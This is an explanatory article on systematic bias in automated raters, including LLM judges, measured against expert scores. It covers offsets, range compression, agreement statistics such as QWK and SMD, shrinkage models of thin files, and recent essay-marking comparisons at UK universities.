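# Systematic bias in automated raters compared with human experts

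## What it means for an automated rater to be biased against an expert standard

An automated rater is a system that scores or ranks items, such as exam essays, patient records, research proposals, job applications or the outputs of other AI systems, without a person judging them. Organisations use automated raters because expert judgement is slow and expensive. They usually check a rater by asking qualified people to score a sample of the same items, and they treat those scores (the expert reference) as the standard. The two sets of scores rarely match exactly. An automated rater is biased against the expert standard when its scores differ from the experts' in a consistent direction, either overall or for some recognisable kind of item, so that the differences don't cancel out over many items.

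Automated raters work in different ways. The essay engines behind many standardised tests are feature-based programs, which measure things like length, vocabulary and grammatical errors. Measurement Inc., which sells such an engine, explains that it predicts a score by matching characteristics of the text with the scores experts gave to earlier essays, rather than reading the essay as a person would. A trained predictor does much the same with other kinds of data. For example, a hospital system might turn a patient's record into a risk score. A test suite runs fixed checks; an online programming course can mark homework by running the student's code on prepared inputs and counting the correct outputs. An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that receives the item in a prompt, usually with a scoring guide (or rubric), and writes a score. A teacher who pastes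 an essay into a chatbot and asks for a mark out of 20 is using one.

### Random and systematic error

A marker who scores the same essay twice will often give it two different marks. If the second mark is as likely to be higher as lower, the error is random, and averaging many markings reduces it. Averaging does not remove systematic error. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve LLM judges score 977 practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times each. Nine of the twelve reached .80 from a single scoring on an index where 1 means perfectly reproducible scores. Averaging the repeated scores made them more consistent but not more accurate. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes judges that pick the better of two answers with reproducibility above .95, yet have a severe tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt.

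The simplest systematic error is an offset, which is the average of the automated score minus the expert score. The automated rater is severe if the offset is negative and lenient if it is positive.

Range compression is a bias towards the middle of the scale, which makes weak items score too high and strong ones too low. The average score can still match the experts' average exactly. Several studies have found that LLM judges avoid extreme ratings, according to *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026).

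Differential bias is an offset that differs between kinds of item or groups of people. Suppose an engine marks typed scripts five points high and handwritten ones five points low. If the two are equally common, the overall offset is zero, but a handwritten script scores ten points lower than a typed one of the same quality. Analysts can reveal this bias by computing the offset separately for each group, as *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) recommends.

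A rater can appear to compress scores even when it doesn't. An essay that experts place in the top fifth probably got there partly by luck, such as a generous marker or a good day, so any second rater, human or machine, will tend to score it lower. The reverse happens at the bottom. This effect, known as regression to the mean, explains some of the gap Sunkavalli found on the ENEM essays, where his judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human mark on average and the strongest fifth 216 points below it, on a scale of 0 to 1000. To separate compression from regression to the mean, he used ASAP, a collection of English school essays that each carry marks from two trained raters. He sorted the essays by the first rater's mark and compared the judges' scores with the marks of the second rater, whose luck played no part in the sorting. The judges clearly compressed scores on two of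 the four essay sets, showed no compression on one, and showed the opposite pattern on the last. Compression is therefore real, but it can't be assumed for a new exam without checking.

### Six items and two raters

Two hypothetical automated raters score six items that experts have also scored out of 100. The severe rater gives every item 10 points less than the experts do. The compressed rater matches the experts' average of 65, but its score for each item is only six-tenths as far from that average as the experts' score.

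| Item | Expert score | Severe rater | Compressed rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 56 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 62 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 68 |
| E | 80 | 70 | 74 |
| F | 90 | 80 | 80 |

If the pass mark (the cut score) is 55, the experts fail A and B. The severe rater also fails C, who should pass by the experts' standard. The compressed rater fails only A, because it gives B a 56.

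If the cut score rises to 75, say for a distinction, the experts award it to E and F, while both automated raters award it only to F. The compressed rater, which was too lenient at the lower cut score, is now too severe, even though its scores haven't changed and its offset over the six items is zero. The severe rater errs only toward severity, wherever the cut score is set.

Pearson correlation, the statistic people use most often, is exactly 1 for both. It measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and adding a constant to one set or shrinking its spread leaves the line just as straight. This follows from the formula, so collecting more data doesn't change it.

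### What the agreement figures report

Quadratically weighted kappa (QWK) is the most common measure of agreement in studies of LLM essay scoring, according to *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025). It squares each difference between two raters' scores, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference, and compares the resulting disagreement with what chance would produce. A value of 1 means identical scores, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

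Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, showed that the usual definition, which involves tables of counts and weights, reduces to one minus a ratio: the sum of squared differences between the two raters, over the sum to expect if their scores were unrelated. Rearranged in terms of averages and spreads, with *a* for the automated scores and *e* for the expert ones, it becomes:

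QWK = 2 × cov(*a*, *e*) / [var(*a*) + var(*e*) + (mean(*a*) − mean(*e*))²]

The last term is the offset. It increases the denominator and so lowers QWK, but squaring removes its sign. The severe rater above has a QWK of 0.85, and so would a rater that scored 10 points too high throughout. The compressed rater has a QWK of 0.88. On the conventional scale used in *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), values of 0.80 and above count as "almost perfect" agreement. According to the same paper, QWK also depends on how the scores are distributed and how the scale is defined, which makes values from different exams hard to compare.

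Sunkavalli's twelve judges show the same pattern. All correlated with the human marks at between .47 and .56, but their offsets on the same essays ranged from 30 points too lenient (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 too severe (Claude Sonnet 4.6), a spread of 219 points. QWK varied more, from .18 to .38, but someone choosing a judge by QWK could still pick a badly biased one. Claude Opus 4.6, which was 147 points too severe, had a slightly higher QWK than Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which was 23 points too severe.

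Testing organisations account for this by also reporting a signed statistic, the standardised mean difference (SMD), which is the offset divided by the standard deviation of the human scores. The Texas Education Agency lists it beside exact agreement and QWK in its *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, an evaluation of scoring for the state's exams. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, give the customary limits as a QWK or correlation of at least .70 and an SMD below .15 in absolute value. In the six-item example, the severe rater fails the SMD test because its scores are more than half a standard deviation too low, while the compressed rater has an SMD of zero and meets all the limits.

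Casabianca and colleagues at the testing company ETS study a measure that penalizes both faults. It shows how much better the automated score predicts the experts' "true" score (the average that many raters would give the item) than guessing the overall mean for everyone. It equals the squared correlation minus a penalty for the difference in means and a penalty for the wrong spread. If the expert scores in the table are true scores, the severe rater gets 0.66 and the compressed one 0.84. Estimating the measure requires some items with two or more human ratings, which many datasets lack. The result can also differ sharply from the older figures. ETS found one test item with a QWK of .86 and an SMD of .01, both fine by the usual rules, where the new measure was .25.

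Two coefficients from other fields, Lin's concordance coefficient and the absolute-agreement form of the intraclass correlation, also fall when the averages differ. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), which presents a system that summarises mental-health records, compared the number of errors an LLM judge reported in each summary with the number a human annotator upheld. The rank correlation was .768, but Lin's coefficient was .103. The judge put the summaries in a sensible order but over-reported by an average of 4.3 errors per summary, although one summary with 100 reported errors and 5 upheld raises that average considerably. The judge may be good enough for deciding which of two summaries is worse, but its counts are useless as error rates.

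A rater whose average offset is near zero can still be wrong on individual answers. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, compared an LLM judge with three blind human reviewers on 45 answers to German law problems. Averaged over all the answers, the judge's scores were 0.01 points below the reviewers' mean on a 100-point scale, but on a typical answer the judge differed from that mean by 10.8 points. These errors cancelled out in the average, so they would matter little when estimating a class average but could change whether a student near the pass mark passes.

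### Why experts are the reference, and how far that goes

Most of these items have no answer key. Essays, legal opinions and proposals are written for expert readers, the institutions involved already act on expert judgement, and many automated raters are designed to predict expert scores. Comparing automated scores with expert scores is therefore the natural first check.

Experts disagree with each other, sometimes by a lot. Nagl and colleagues cite an experiment by Hufeld (2024) in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' law exams. The highest and lowest grades for an answer were on average 6.47 points apart on a scale of 0 to 18. In Nagl and colleagues' own study, the highest and lowest scores from an answer's three reviewers differed by 23.9 points out of 100.

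This limits the agreement any rater can reach. Suppose two experts' scores correlate at .64, and their errors are independent and equally large. A machine that reproduced the experts' true scores perfectly would still correlate with either expert at only .80, the square root of .64, because the expert's own errors lower the correlation. Casabianca and colleagues divide an observed correlation between machine and expert by the square root of the correlation between experts to estimate how well the machine tracks the true score. An automated rater can therefore agree with one expert better than a second expert does without being better than experts. On one ASAP essay set, Sunkavalli's best judge correlated with a human rater at .69, while the other human rater correlated with that rater at .62. The ceiling there is about .79.

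Disagreement among experts can also make an automated rater look better than it is. Nagl and colleagues correctly conclude that their judge falls within the range of human disagreement, but a wider range is easier to fall within. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites earlier work making a similar point, that uncertain human labels can make a machine look human-level. It also reports the offset, because high agreement can hide a difference in scores.

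Disagreement between experts affects offsets less than correlations. Random disagreement averages out over hundreds of items, so two experts who differ on individual essays can still have nearly the same average score. On the ASAP sets, the two trained raters' averages differed by about 1% of the score range or less, while the averages of eleven LLM judges were spread over 15 to 33% of it. Sunkavalli points out that it is a bit unfair to compare the extremes of eleven judges with the gap between two raters, but in his matched comparison of standard deviations, the judges' spread is still 8 to 15 times that of the human pair.

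None of this shows who is wrong, because the "true score" is only the average of what many experts would say, and it includes any mistake they all share. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) point out that people and models may also agree simply because they have similar biases. The results also depend heavily on who counts as the reference. Over their datasets with graded ratings, every model they tested (the models of 2024) correlated better with non-experts than with experts. Consistency doesn't show who is right either, since both sides can be consistent and still disagree. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared a panel of twelve graduate students with a panel of six LLMs. Each panel's average was highly reliable on every scale they tried, but agreement between the two panels was consistently lower.

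Sunkavalli's ENEM marks came from online practice platforms that release no information about their markers. A judge described as 189 points too severe is therefore too severe by those platforms' standard, which may be generous. The 219-point gap between the judges doesn't depend on that standard, and at most one of two judges that far apart can be scoring at the right level.

A study's design determines what it can establish about bias. Having experts and the machine score the same items gives the size and direction of the gap between them, and using several experts per item shows whether that gap is large compared with the experts' disagreement with one another. Experts' comments on the automated scores suggest what those scores leave out, though people are sometimes wrong about what influenced their judgement. Showing that a suspected cause produces the gap takes an experiment that changes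 what the automated rater reads, or what it learned from, and holds everything else fixed. Only a later fact, such as a patient's recovery or a failed replication, can help show whether the expert or the machine was more accurate, and many items never get one. Records from systems already in use show what happened to the people they scored, but usually lack a clean comparison group. Trials of corrections measure the bias on an anchor set, which both experts and the machine have scored, and then test how much of it a simple adjustment removes on new items.

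## Why a rater that works from documents should err in a predictable direction

An automated rater usually judges an item from a file, such as an essay script, a set of clinical notes or a CV. The file is an imperfect guide to quality, because it may be short, out of date or badly written. The rater with the smallest average error therefore moves each score towards the average for items of that kind, and moves it further when the file is less informative. This adjustment, which statisticians call shrinkage, compresses the range of scores.

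Wainer (2000) traces the idea to Francis Galton, who pointed out in 1889 that predictions from imprecise measurements always vary less than the measurements do. Wainer also explains an equation, named after the psychologist Truman Kelley, that estimates a person's true test score by moving the observed score towards their group's average. The less reliable the test, the further the score moves. Economists use the same equation to study hiring. *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977) analyses a model in which an employer sees a test score that equals a worker's true skill plus a random error, and pays the worker according to the skill the score predicts. An automated rater is in much the same position as that employer, except that it sees a file instead of a test score.

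### The model in numbers

Suppose quality averages 50 across all items, with a variance of 225 (a standard deviation of 15). The file gives a signal, which equals the item's true quality plus a random error that averages zero. The variance of that error is the noise variance. If both quality and error follow normal distributions, the best estimate is:

score = 50 + *w* × (signal − 50), where *w* = 225 / (225 + noise variance)

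The weight *w* is the share of the variation in signals that comes from real differences in quality. It is 1 when there is no noise, so the score equals the signal, and it approaches 0 as noise increases, which moves every item's score toward 50.

An item of quality 80 whose signal is also 80 gets a different score depending on how well it is documented. If it is well documented, with a noise variance of 25, the weight is 0.9 and the score is 77. If it is thinly documented, with a noise variance of 675, the weight is 0.25 and the score is 57.5.

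Now suppose an expert reads the same thin file but also knows something that isn't in it, perhaps from having worked with the applicant. This knowledge is an independent signal with a value of 80 and a noise variance of 75. The best way to combine independent signals is to weight each by one over its variance. The general average, the file and the private knowledge then have weights in the ratio 3:1:9, so the expert's score is (3 × 50 + 1 × 80 + 9 × 80) / 13, or about 73.

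The table gives the scores for other levels of quality, again with signals that match the true quality.

| True quality | Automated score, well documented | Automated score, thinly documented | Expert score, thin file plus private knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 77 | 57.5 | 73.1 |
| 65 | 63.5 | 53.8 | 61.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 23 | 42.5 | 26.9 |

The expert also shrinks scores toward the middle, but less. On thin files, the automated score is therefore about 16 points below the expert's for an item of quality 80 and about 16 points above it for an item of quality 20. These gaps cancel out over all items, so the automated scores show range compression but zero offset.

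Shrinkage doesn't change the order of the items if every item has the same weight. Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, makes this point about test scores that all move towards one average. The order can change when some items are better documented than others. A well-documented item of quality 65 scores 63.5, ahead of the thinly documented item of quality 80, so a funder with money for only one of them would pick the worse one.

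### Right for a given score, wrong for a given quality

When the file on a thinly documented item suggests a quality of 80, the best estimate is 57.5, even if the item is really worth 80, because the rater has only the file. Because of regression to the mean, the true quality of all items with such files averages 57.5, and only about 4% of them are really worth 80 or more. Someone who acts on the score will be right on average.

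Aigner and Cain give the average score for items of a given quality as (1 − *w*) × 50 + *w* × quality. For thinly documented items whose true quality is 80, this average is 57.5, which is 22.5 points too low. Both results are correct because they average over different sets of items. An administrator who checks whether items with a score of 57 are worth 57 on average will find nothing wrong, even though an applicant who is worth 80 has good reason to complain.

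Taking the file at face value would remove this bias, but the average squared error on thinly documented items would be 675, compared with 169 for the shrunken scores. According to Brennan, smaller error is the most common reason for preferring shrunken estimates, but he thinks they have substantial drawbacks. One of his objections is that a person has a different estimate for every group he or she belongs to. For example, the score for a proposal from a new laboratory at a famous university could move towards the average for new laboratories or the average for that university, and the equation doesn't determine which to use.

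### What happens at a cut score

Errors that cancel out over all items don't cancel out when only the best are chosen. In the example, 25% of items are worth 60 or more. If the cut score is 60, about 24% of well-documented items pass but only 9% of thinly documented ones do, although the two groups are equally good. An expert with the extra signal would pass 22% of the thinly documented group. The effect reverses at the bottom of the scale. An organisation that drops everything scoring below 40 loses 24% of the well-documented items and 9% of the others, so a weak item is more likely to be kept if it is thinly documented.

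Aigner and Cain describe an extreme case in which a test measures one group perfectly and gives no information about another. An unprejudiced employer who hires only people whose predicted skill is above average would then hire half of the first group and nobody from the second. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) reports a similar result from earlier work, in which a selector that uses best estimates takes too few candidates from the group with noisier measurements whenever it selects fewer than half of all candidates. It also describes a model in which those candidates make less effort, which would turn a measurement error into a real difference in quality. The basic argument doesn't require a normal distribution. *Statistical discrimination and statistical informativeness* (2022) uses a general theorem about information to show that this kind of discrimination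 arises from differences in how much people's observable traits reveal about their skill.

Thin files also tend to be more common in some groups than others. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study of American consumer credit, estimates that credit scores are substantially less precise for low-income and minority mortgage applicants. It also estimates that these applicants have a higher average risk of default, so noise isn't the only reason their scores differ.

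These results depend on the rater shrinking its scores. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) considers a selector that takes the candidates with the highest estimates, regardless of group. In the example, a rater that did not shrink its scores would pass 37% of thinly documented items and 26% of well-documented ones at a cut score of 60. The thinly documented group would then have the advantage, because noise pushes more of its average items above the cut score.

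The rater may also penalise uncertainty itself. Aigner and Cain model an employer who dislikes risk and lowers each worker's predicted skill in proportion to the remaining variance. In the example, that variance is 169 for thinly documented items and 22.5 for well-documented ones. If the penalty is a twentieth of a point per unit of variance, thinly documented items lose 8.4 points and well-documented ones lose 1.1. The penalty lowers the score of every thinly documented item, including the weak ones. Aigner and Cain doubted that such penalties were large enough to explain real wage gaps, partly because large firms can spread the risk over many workers. An automated rater can acquire a penalty much more easily, for instance from a rubric instruction to give the lower mark when in doubt.

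### Whether automated raters really shrink

Trained predictors should usually err in a predictable direction, because developers commonly train them to minimise squared error, and the prediction that does this is the average outcome among cases that look alike. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, 2025) studies models that estimate wealth in African communities from satellite images. The models overestimate the wealth of poor places and underestimate that of rich ones, and high overall accuracy doesn't remove this bias. Scarce training data adds to it. If the training data contains one place with a wealth index of 80 and thousands of similar places at around 70, the model will predict something closer to 70 for the next place with an index of 80.

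Shrinkage also makes improvements look smaller. Pettersson and colleagues show that if predictions shrink by a constant factor, so does the measured effect of a programme. With a weight of 0.25, a training scheme that raised quality by 10 points would appear to raise it by 2.5.

It is less clear that LLM judges should shrink their scores towards the middle, because most have not been trained to minimise error on the particular exam or proposal they are scoring. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, gave nine LLMs simple estimation tasks, such as locating a marker on a line or judging how long a conversation lasted. Llama-4 Maverick's estimates of line length moved towards the middle of the range, as people's do. A model with a crude habit of answering near the middle would produce the same pattern, so the researchers also changed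 the conditions, for example by blurring the images, and checked whether the models then relied more on their prior expectations, as Bayesian theory predicts. More accurate models generally showed stronger evidence of this behaviour, but there were exceptions, such as GPT-5 Mini, which was nearly perfect on text but combined text with images inefficiently.

*Variable names provide priors* (2026) tests more recent models on numerical prediction, using variable names that suggest one relationship and examples in the prompt that contradict it. A Bayesian model, which updates a prior expectation as evidence arrives, closely described how four of the five LLMs changed their predictions with up to 20 examples. Gemini 3 Flash started with a probability of 0.92 for the relationship the names suggested, and each contradicting example multiplied the odds against it by about 1.5. At that rate, about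 six examples would bring the probability down to a half.

The evidence doesn't fit this explanation exactly. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), two LLMs made judgements about men and women, and their final probabilities were consistently lower than their own stated priors and likelihoods implied. The errors were small compared with the spread among human participants, but they went in one direction instead of towards the middle.

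Shrinkage is a plausible but incomplete explanation for an LLM judge's errors. On the Brazilian essays, Sunkavalli's judges lowered the scores of the strongest fifth far more than they raised those of the weakest. The basic model predicts symmetrical errors, so something else must have made those judges severe.

### When missing evidence counts as bad evidence

In the basic model, an item with almost no documentation scores about 50. Many raters instead follow a checklist and give points only for what the file shows. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. An item that meets eight criteria but has only five documented in its file gets 50 when it should score 80. Another item that meets two, with one documented, gets 10 when it should score 20. Both scores are too low, so this rater is severe at every level of quality, whereas shrinkage would have raised the weaker item's score.

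Lowering a score when evidence is missing is often right, but the correct amount depends on how people compile the files being rated. Suppose 60% of items meet some criterion, and authors mention it in half of the cases where it is met. If a file doesn't mention it, the probability that the item meets the criterion falls from 60% to 43% (0.3 / 0.7). If authors mention it 95% of the time, the probability falls to 7%. It falls to zero only if they always mention it, but a checklist rater treats it as zero in all three cases.

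LLMs make a related mistake when they read records. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, built 2,500 pairs of questions that listed the same facts and differed only in whether the list was complete. For example, a question asks whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title, and none of the listed titles contains it. The answer is no if the list is the official index of the whole conference, but unknown if it is the top 20 results of a keyword search. Models from three LLM families often answered "no" when the list was partial, especially when the wording only implied that it was. Changing the prompt made the models more or less cautious, but didn't consistently make them better at telling complete lists from partial ones.

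Mistaking "not mentioned" for "not present" lowers the score if the missing thing is a merit, such as a qualification, and raises it if the missing thing is a fault, such as a complication that a surgeon left out of the notes.

Sometimes an LLM judge doesn't respond to missing evidence, so it overrates an incomplete item. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), LLMs used a rubric to screen résumés from which the researchers had removed evidence of a required qualification. The models detected between 26% (MiniMax-M3) and 87% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) of the removals, but all of them reliably detected preferred qualifications that the researchers had added. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) calls a similar weakness in judging AI-written clinical notes "omission blindness".

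### Files that make items look better than they are

People write many documents to persuade. Applicants list their successes, and companies publish the case studies that went well. *Beyond the Resumé* (2026), which presents an automated interviewing system, gives the example of an applicant whose résumé claimed that a fraud-detection model had gone into use. In the interview, the applicant explained that it hadn't, because of a reorganisation of the compliance department. The system's LLM judge then slightly lowered its rating of the applicant's record of delivering such systems. A rater with only the résumé would have had no reason to do so.

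Suppose every file overstates quality by 10 points and the rater doesn't correct for it. Well-documented items then score 9 points too high and thinly documented ones 2.5, because the rater gives more weight to fuller files. If the exaggeration is the same for everyone and its size is known, the rater can subtract it, just as Aigner and Cain note that an employer can remove a constant error. But in practice, some writers exaggerate more than others. If half of them add 20 points and the rest add nothing, subtracting the average of 10 leaves the exaggerated files 10 points too high and the accurate ones 10 points too low, before any shrinkage.

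Selective records can also distort the average that the rater shrinks its scores towards. Suppose the rater has learned from published examples that are mostly successes, so it takes the average quality to be 60 instead of 50. A thinly documented item then gains 7.5 points and a well-documented one gains 1. Aigner and Cain assume that employers get group averages right, because those who don't lose out to competitors. That assumption is weaker for automated raters, because an organisation that uses one may never find out about the rater's mistakes.

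### When the training labels measure something else

A trained rater learns to predict the labels in its training data, which are often a proxy for what the organisation cares about. A company that wants to find good engineers might train a system on who got promoted. A hospital that wants to find the sickest patients might train one on the cost of their care. Even a system that predicts promotion or cost perfectly will reproduce whatever else influences them, such as a manager's favouritism or a patient's difficulty in getting an appointment.

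Developers often tune LLMs on the preferences of people who aren't experts in the subject. If lay readers scored fluent answers 10 points higher than experts did, a rater that learned perfectly from the lay readers' scores would do the same. Bavaresco and colleagues found that models agreed more with non-experts than with experts, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it.

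In the basic model, a fuller file brings the score closer to the true quality, but if the rater was trained on labels that measure a proxy, it brings the score closer to the proxy instead. Better documentation and more training data of the same kind will not fix this error, so the organisation needs different labels.

### What experts know and haven't written down

The private signal in the example is one form of tacit knowledge, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". For instance, people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd but can't tell a stranger how to do the same.

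The sociologist Harry Collins argues that knowledge goes unwritten for different reasons. Some of it is easy to write down, but people keep it secret or never think to mention it. Bodily skills, such as riding a bicycle, are hard to put into words. Other knowledge belongs to a community and is learned by taking part, such as a profession's sense of what counts as acceptable work. A better-designed form would capture a fact that people hadn't thought to mention, but it probably wouldn't capture that sense of what is acceptable.

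Collins and Robert Evans also distinguish the ability to do a field's work (contributory expertise) from the ability to talk about it fluently (interactional expertise). An outsider can acquire the second by spending a lot of time with practitioners. An LLM is trained on much of what many professions have written, so its abilities are presumably closer to interactional than to contributory expertise.

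Tacit knowledge can improve an expert's score in two ways. The expert may know additional facts about the item, as in the example, or she may read the same file better because experience has taught her which details matter. If better reading reduced the noise variance from 675 to 225, the weight would rise to 0.5, and the item of quality 80 would score 65 without any outside information.

Brookings' *Why gen AI can't fully replace us (for now)* argues that a system calibrated on documented data cannot capture such knowledge. The commentary draws on 668 effect estimates from 102 randomised trials of programmes that help people find work. The programmes' design and context explained about 30% of the differences between those estimates. The other 70% could be measurement error or missing variables, or some of it could reflect the know-how of the people running the programmes. The commentary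 favours the last explanation, but the 70% figure doesn't support it over the others. To find out, researchers would need to measure practitioners' skill separately and see whether it predicts which programmes work.

### Learning rules that nobody wrote down

The strongest reply to the argument from tacit knowledge is that machines no longer need written rules. Nobody can fully state how to recognise a face, yet face-recognition systems learn to do it from labelled photographs. Similarly, an essay-scoring engine can learn what experienced markers reward from thousands of scored essays, even if the markers can't explain it. Polanyi's point is therefore a weak argument against learning expertise from examples, though it remains a good one against programming it by hand.

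But training on examples can only improve how a system reads the file; it can't supply a fact that has left no trace there. Suppose, in the model, that developers train a system on an unlimited number of thin files, each labelled with the score of an expert who also had the private signal. For files that read 80, the experts' scores will average 57.5. Some of those experts knew that the item was excellent and others knew that it was mediocre, but the system can't tell their files apart, so it will learn to give 57.5, the same score it would have learned without the experts' extra knowledge.

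Real files often contain indirect evidence of facts they don't state. If colleagues send their hardest cases to a surgeon they trust, her case list partly reflects their opinion of her. Experiments, such as adding the missing facts to the file, are therefore needed to determine how much of the gap between automated and expert ratings comes from missing facts and how much from poor reading.

### Broken legs, noise and prejudice

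In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to judging individuals by group statistics at all. Even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he argued, a particular delinquent doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending, because what he does depends on his own life. Paul Meehl, another psychologist, agreed that every case is unique but didn't think this made group statistics useless. He wanted to know when a fact about one person should override them.

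In his best-known example, a formula based on a professor's regular cinema visits predicts that he will almost certainly go tonight. But he has just broken his leg, and anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. A broken leg is too rare to be part of the formula, but it is easy to verify, and its effect on the outcome is obvious. In the model, it is a private signal with almost no noise. If the noise variance is 1, the signal's weight against the general average is 225/226, so the file has almost no effect on the prediction.

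Most of what experts know privately is less reliable than the fact that someone has a broken leg, which would justify overriding a statistical prediction that they will go to the cinema tonight. The philosophers Bishop and Trout discuss a review by Grove and Meehl (1996) of studies that compared people's predictions with those of statistical rules on the same cases. The rules were at least as reliable as the people and usually more so, even though the people often had more information. This suggests that the extra information was often worth little, or that people used it badly.

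An expert who trusts a useless private signal is less accurate than a rater that uses only the file. Suppose the expert's impressions vary across items as much as a genuine signal would but are unrelated to quality, and the expert still trusts them as much as in the example. The expert's average squared error is then about 340, compared with 52 for an expert with a genuine signal, 169 for the automated rater, and 225 for a rater that gives every item 50.

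Prejudice leads to a different error. Suppose the expert's private signal is informative but 10 points too low for applicants from unfashionable universities. The expert gives it a weight of 9/13, so these applicants lose about 7 points. A study that took the expert's scores as the standard would then find that the automated rater favoured these applicants by an extra 7 points or so, and might report that it was too lenient towards them.

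## Side-by-side marking of student work

Universities and exam boards hold many essays that experts have already marked, so researchers can test an automated rater for severity and compression by having it mark the same essays and comparing the marks. Recent comparisons usually show compression, but their results differ on whether LLM judges mark too high or too low. Some of the reported compression comes from errors in the human marks.

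### Degree classes at three universities

OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment* (May 2026) describes a test in which three LLMs marked 761 undergraduate psychology essays. The essays came from 125 volunteers at three UK universities, who had submitted them for assessment between 2022 and 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each gave every essay a mark out of 100, and the researchers averaged the three marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models. The project's technical paper, *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), gives fuller results for 608 of the essays. The researchers used the other 153 to choose the prompts.

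UK universities group marks into classes. A first is 70 or above, an upper second is 60 to 69, a lower second is 50 to 59 and a third is 40 to 49. The table shows how often the combined LLM mark fell in the same class as the human mark.

| University | Essays | Type of work | Same class | Typical error of combined LLM mark | Typical error if every essay got the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
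| Cambridge | 133 | Invigilated exams | 63% | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Nottingham | 172 | Exams and coursework | 53% | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | Coursework | 35% | 10.5 | 11.2 |

The typical errors are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large mistakes. The last column is the standard deviation of the human marks, which is also the error from giving every essay the university's average mark. The LLMs did clearly better than that at Cambridge but only slightly better at the other two universities. Giving every essay an upper second would have matched the human class for 53% of the Cambridge essays and 36% of the Manchester ones. This comparison is fair because the prompts told the models how common each grade was.

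Human markers also disagree with each other. Corsi and colleagues cite older studies of university marking in which the correlation between two markers ranged from .47 to .93. The rank correlation between the combined LLM mark and the human mark was .68 at Cambridge and .48 at Nottingham, both within that range, and .39 at Manchester Metropolitan, which is below it.

We can't tell from this study whether LLMs mark exams better than coursework, because the universities also differ in their students, assignments and markers, and only Nottingham supplied both kinds of work. In *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, a University of Cambridge news article about the project, the researchers suspect that the range of grades explains the difference between universities, because LLMs do worst on very good and very bad essays and Manchester Metropolitan had more of them. Their later analysis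 mostly rules this out. The average error was 3.1 points larger at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge, and differences in the mix of grades explained only 0.4 points of that. Even among essays with human marks in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 points at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge. The remaining difference could come from the assignments, the students' writing or less consistent human marking.

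### Offsets in both directions

All three models in the OPRAISE test were severe at all three universities. Their offsets ranged from −0.8 points (Gemini at Nottingham) to −4.2 (Claude at Cambridge).

In a Cardiff University study, *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) mostly found the opposite. They had the ChatGPT models GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays. Each model scored seven criteria, such as content and presentation, and the researchers combined these scores into an overall mark using the course's weights. They prompted each model in four ways, which gave eight sets of marks. The human average was 66.1. Six of the eight LLM averages were significantly higher, one was about the same and one was lower.

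GPT-5.1's average mark varied a lot with how the researchers presented the essays. When it received only the rubric and an essay, its average was 3.6 points below the human one. When it used the same rubric but marked the essays one after another in a single chat, its average was 7.3 points above. Kay and colleagues suspect that its marks drifted upwards as the chat went on, but they didn't analyse the effect of order. When they supplied human marks as guidance, with or without written feedback, its averages were about 2 to 5 points too high.

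GPT-4o differed from the human markers more on the separate criteria than on the overall marks. In the single-chat condition, it scored content 16.1 points higher than they did on average. When given only the rubric and an essay, it scored presentation 8 points lower. Differences like these partly cancel out in a weighted total. Cardiff University's summary of the study, *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026), mentions a 40-mark difference on an individual essay, but that was for the organisation criterion alone. The largest difference in an overall mark was 24 points.

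The two studies used different subjects, models, prompts and markers, so we can't tell which of these made the psychology marks low and the bioscience marks high. Only one academic marked each Cardiff essay, and a strict group of academics would make any LLM look lenient. In Sunkavalli's larger audit, severity was much more common. Eleven of his twelve judges scored below the human marks on the Brazilian essays, and all eleven judges that scored the English ASAP essays were severe on all four sets.

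### Sorting essays by one noisy mark

OPRAISE and Kay and colleagues both report that automated marks are strongly compressed. In the OPRAISE test, the automated rater marked essays with a human mark below 50 too high by 11.6 points on average, and Firsts too low by 11.9 points. Kay and colleagues estimate that an LLM would give about 66 to an essay with a human mark of 50 and about 67 to one with a human mark of 80.

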